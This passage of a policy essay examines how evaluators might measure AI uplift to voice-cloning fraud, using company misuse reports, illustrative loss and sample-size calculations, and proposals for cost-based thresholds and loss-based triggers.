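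Evaluators could run a more realistic exercise at a company that had agreed to it. They would research the company, call its staff and ask for a payment to an account the evaluators controlled. This would show whether the second approver or the bank stopped the transfer, which no listening test can do. It still couldn't show whether criminals could launder the money, because the evaluators wouldn't need to hide it.

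### Monitoring criminal use and losses

When AI companies investigate and ban accounts, they learn how some criminals use their products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The network used both manual ChatGPT prompts and an automated chatbot. Users of other banned accounts posed as law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

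OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation, impersonation and talking to victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that criminals mostly added AI to methods they already had. One network in Cambodia wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. These reports are good evidence of where AI saves criminals work, which could help evaluators choose which step to test, but they don't show how much more money the criminals stole.

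These reports include only the criminals a company catches. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that criminals may use several companies' models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. One company may therefore know about the translated messages but not the cloned voice or the payment.

OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more harm than it causes, because one scam script can reach thousands of people, while someone checking a suspicious message may already have decided not to pay.

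Records of losses measure the harm but often not the role of AI. For example, *AI-Enabled Scams Cause Surge in UK Financial Fraud Losses* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes more than £576 million of British losses in 2025 to criminals' use of AI, but that figure is UK Finance's total for all authorised push payment fraud that year, whether or not AI was involved.

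Better police records would help evaluators measure the danger of a single capability. Researchers from Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute want Britain's National Crime Agency to set up an AI crime taskforce, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. The taskforce would collect data from police across the country on how criminal groups use AI, according to Decision Marketing's *Alan Turing Institute calls for new AI Crime Taskforce*. The records would be most useful if they separated cases where investigators found voice-cloning software from cases where the victim only suspected a fake voice.

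### Working backwards from a limit on losses

A capability threshold should follow from a decision about how much harm to tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises OpenAI's framework for not explaining in advance why its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. The loss model used earlier allows a rough calculation of this kind for fraud.

Suppose a government decides that a new voice-cloning system may add no more than $1 billion a year to fraud losses. Criminals make 10 million attempts a year, the average payment is $125,000, and they keep 60% of the money. If the system changes only the success rate, and laundering capacity isn't a limit, the largest tolerable rise is

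Δs = $1 billion / (10 million × $125,000 × 0.6) ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percentage points. If 0.2% of attempts succeed now, the limit is a success rate of about 0.33%.

These inputs are illustrative, and the number of attempts is a guess. At a 0.2% success rate, that number implies 20,000 successful frauds a year. By comparison, the FBI received about 25,000 complaints of business email compromise in 2025.

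An uplift trial would have to be enormous to detect such a small rise. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates without and with the system. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 altogether. If each person received one ten-minute call, the calls alone would take about four years of full-time work for one caller.

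Changing one input at a time gives very different answers.

| Change to the example | Tolerable rise in success rate | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 points | 23,500 |
| 1 million attempts | 1.3 points | 750 |
| 100 million attempts | 0.013 points | 1.8 million |
| Average payment of $2,000 | 8.3 points | About 100 |
| Criminals keep 30% | 0.27 points | 7,300 |
| 2% of attempts already succeed | 0.13 points | 179,000 |

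Nobody knows the number of attempts, so a threshold in percentage points would be little more than a guess. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by using a ratio. In the original example, criminals already keep $1.5 billion a year, so an extra $1 billion means the success rate can rise by two thirds. This holds whether they make 10 million attempts and succeed 0.2% of the time or make one million and succeed 2% of the time.

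A ratio also lets evaluators study an earlier and more common event, such as an employee agreeing to open a payment form. If 20% of people do so without the system, a trial with about 170 people per group could detect a rise of two thirds, to 33%. But this works only if payments rise in the same proportion, and they might not, because a bank or a second approver may stop most of the extra attempts.

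### What a small trial can miss

Suppose evaluators ran the original trial with only 100 people per group. Even if the voice-cloning system raised the success rate to 0.33%, there would be a 59% chance that nobody in either group made a payment. If none of 100 people pays, the true success rate could still be almost 3%, which would mean losses of about $22 billion a year in this example. Evaluators could easily report such a result as "no evidence of uplift".

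Google DeepMind's trials avoided this problem because about half the comparison group invested the bonus anyway. If the odds ratio of 1.52 also applied to fraud, which the study doesn't show, extra losses would be about $780 million a year, below the limit. But the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.28 to 1.81, which corresponds to extra losses of about $420 million to $1.2 billion. Even a comparison with more than 2,000 people, then, wouldn't show whether the system was above or below the limit.

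Larger trials would also mean deceiving more people. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible. They used invented funds and charities, had an ethics committee supervise the work, and explained the deception afterwards with a video and a compulsory quiz. These precautions protect participants but keep the stakes far below those of a real fraud. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers call parents in their child's cloned voice and ask for money. Employers can agree to tests of their own staff, as the university in the large phishing trial did, but employees who fall for one may still fear for their jobs.

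A success-rate trial can also miss the danger completely. In the original example, criminals keep an average of $150 per attempt, counting failures. If a cheap automated caller let them make 6.7 million more attempts, losses would rise by $1 billion even if the calls were no more convincing.

### Thresholds that include cost and availability

That gap is the best argument for a threshold based on what a system can do, what it costs and who can get it. According to research cited by Mai and colleagues, tests of capability alone can misjudge risk because they ignore costs, barriers to entry and scale.

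Google already estimates what cyberattacks cost the attackers. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases, and asked one or two experts per case what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Evaluators could estimate the costs of fraud the same way, separating finding a target, holding the conversation and recruiting a money mule. A threshold might then cover any system that lets a beginner run convincing scam calls for less than a dollar each, even if a skilled human caller would succeed more often.

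Under such a threshold, a voice model with strict identity checks would count as less dangerous than the same model free to download, so companies would have a reason to add checks. But costs and availability can change after release. A language model that is too expensive for scammers one year may be cheap enough the next, and a developer can't predict which other tools criminals will combine with it. Regulators would have to repeat the assessment, perhaps every year, and they couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded.

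### Triggers based on observed losses

Another proposal is to require action when recorded losses pass a set level. This would count real harm from any combination of tools, including free ones, and wouldn't require guessing the number of attempts.

But a loss trigger would act late. If extra losses doubled every six months and the figures came out nine months after the event, losses would be about 2.8 times the trigger level by the time anyone knew they had reached it. A few very large cases can also push up the total, as they did in Singapore in 2024, so a trigger should probably depend on the number of cases as well as the amount lost.

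Attributing losses to AI matters more if the trigger restricts a particular product. A voice-cloning company could reasonably object if it lost customers because total fraud had risen. A rise in losses is a better trigger for an investigation or stricter payment checks, which would help whether or not AI was the cause. The recent increase in business email compromise in Singapore would justify that kind of response now, even without proof that criminals used cloned voices.

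### Tests at the limiting step and of narrow systems

Evaluators with a small budget could learn more by testing whether AI can overcome whatever currently limits criminals, as Meta plans to do for fraud. If a group has too few money mules, for example, testing whether an AI system can recruit them is more useful than running another listening experiment. Interviews with former scam workers and records from banned accounts can help identify the limit. But the limit differs between groups, and once AI removes it, another may take its place, so a system that passed one year might need a different test the next.

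Testing only general-purpose models would miss many of the systems that matter for impersonation. The AI Security Institute plans to test criminal uses of AI beyond text, and to extend its tests to consumer apps that generate or edit content. These apps can be narrow products made by small companies. Evaluators should also test combinations of systems, because a voice converter and a language model may be much more useful to a fraudster together than separately.

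The main objection is that testing would burden the makers of harmless tools. A large AI company can afford a trial with thousands of participants, but a small developer who helps people with throat cancer keep their own voices probably can't. A public body could reduce that burden by paying to test a few widely used products each year. It could start by checking whether a product lets a stranger clone someone's voice without consent. Consumer Reports did this for six companies without having to deceive any victims.
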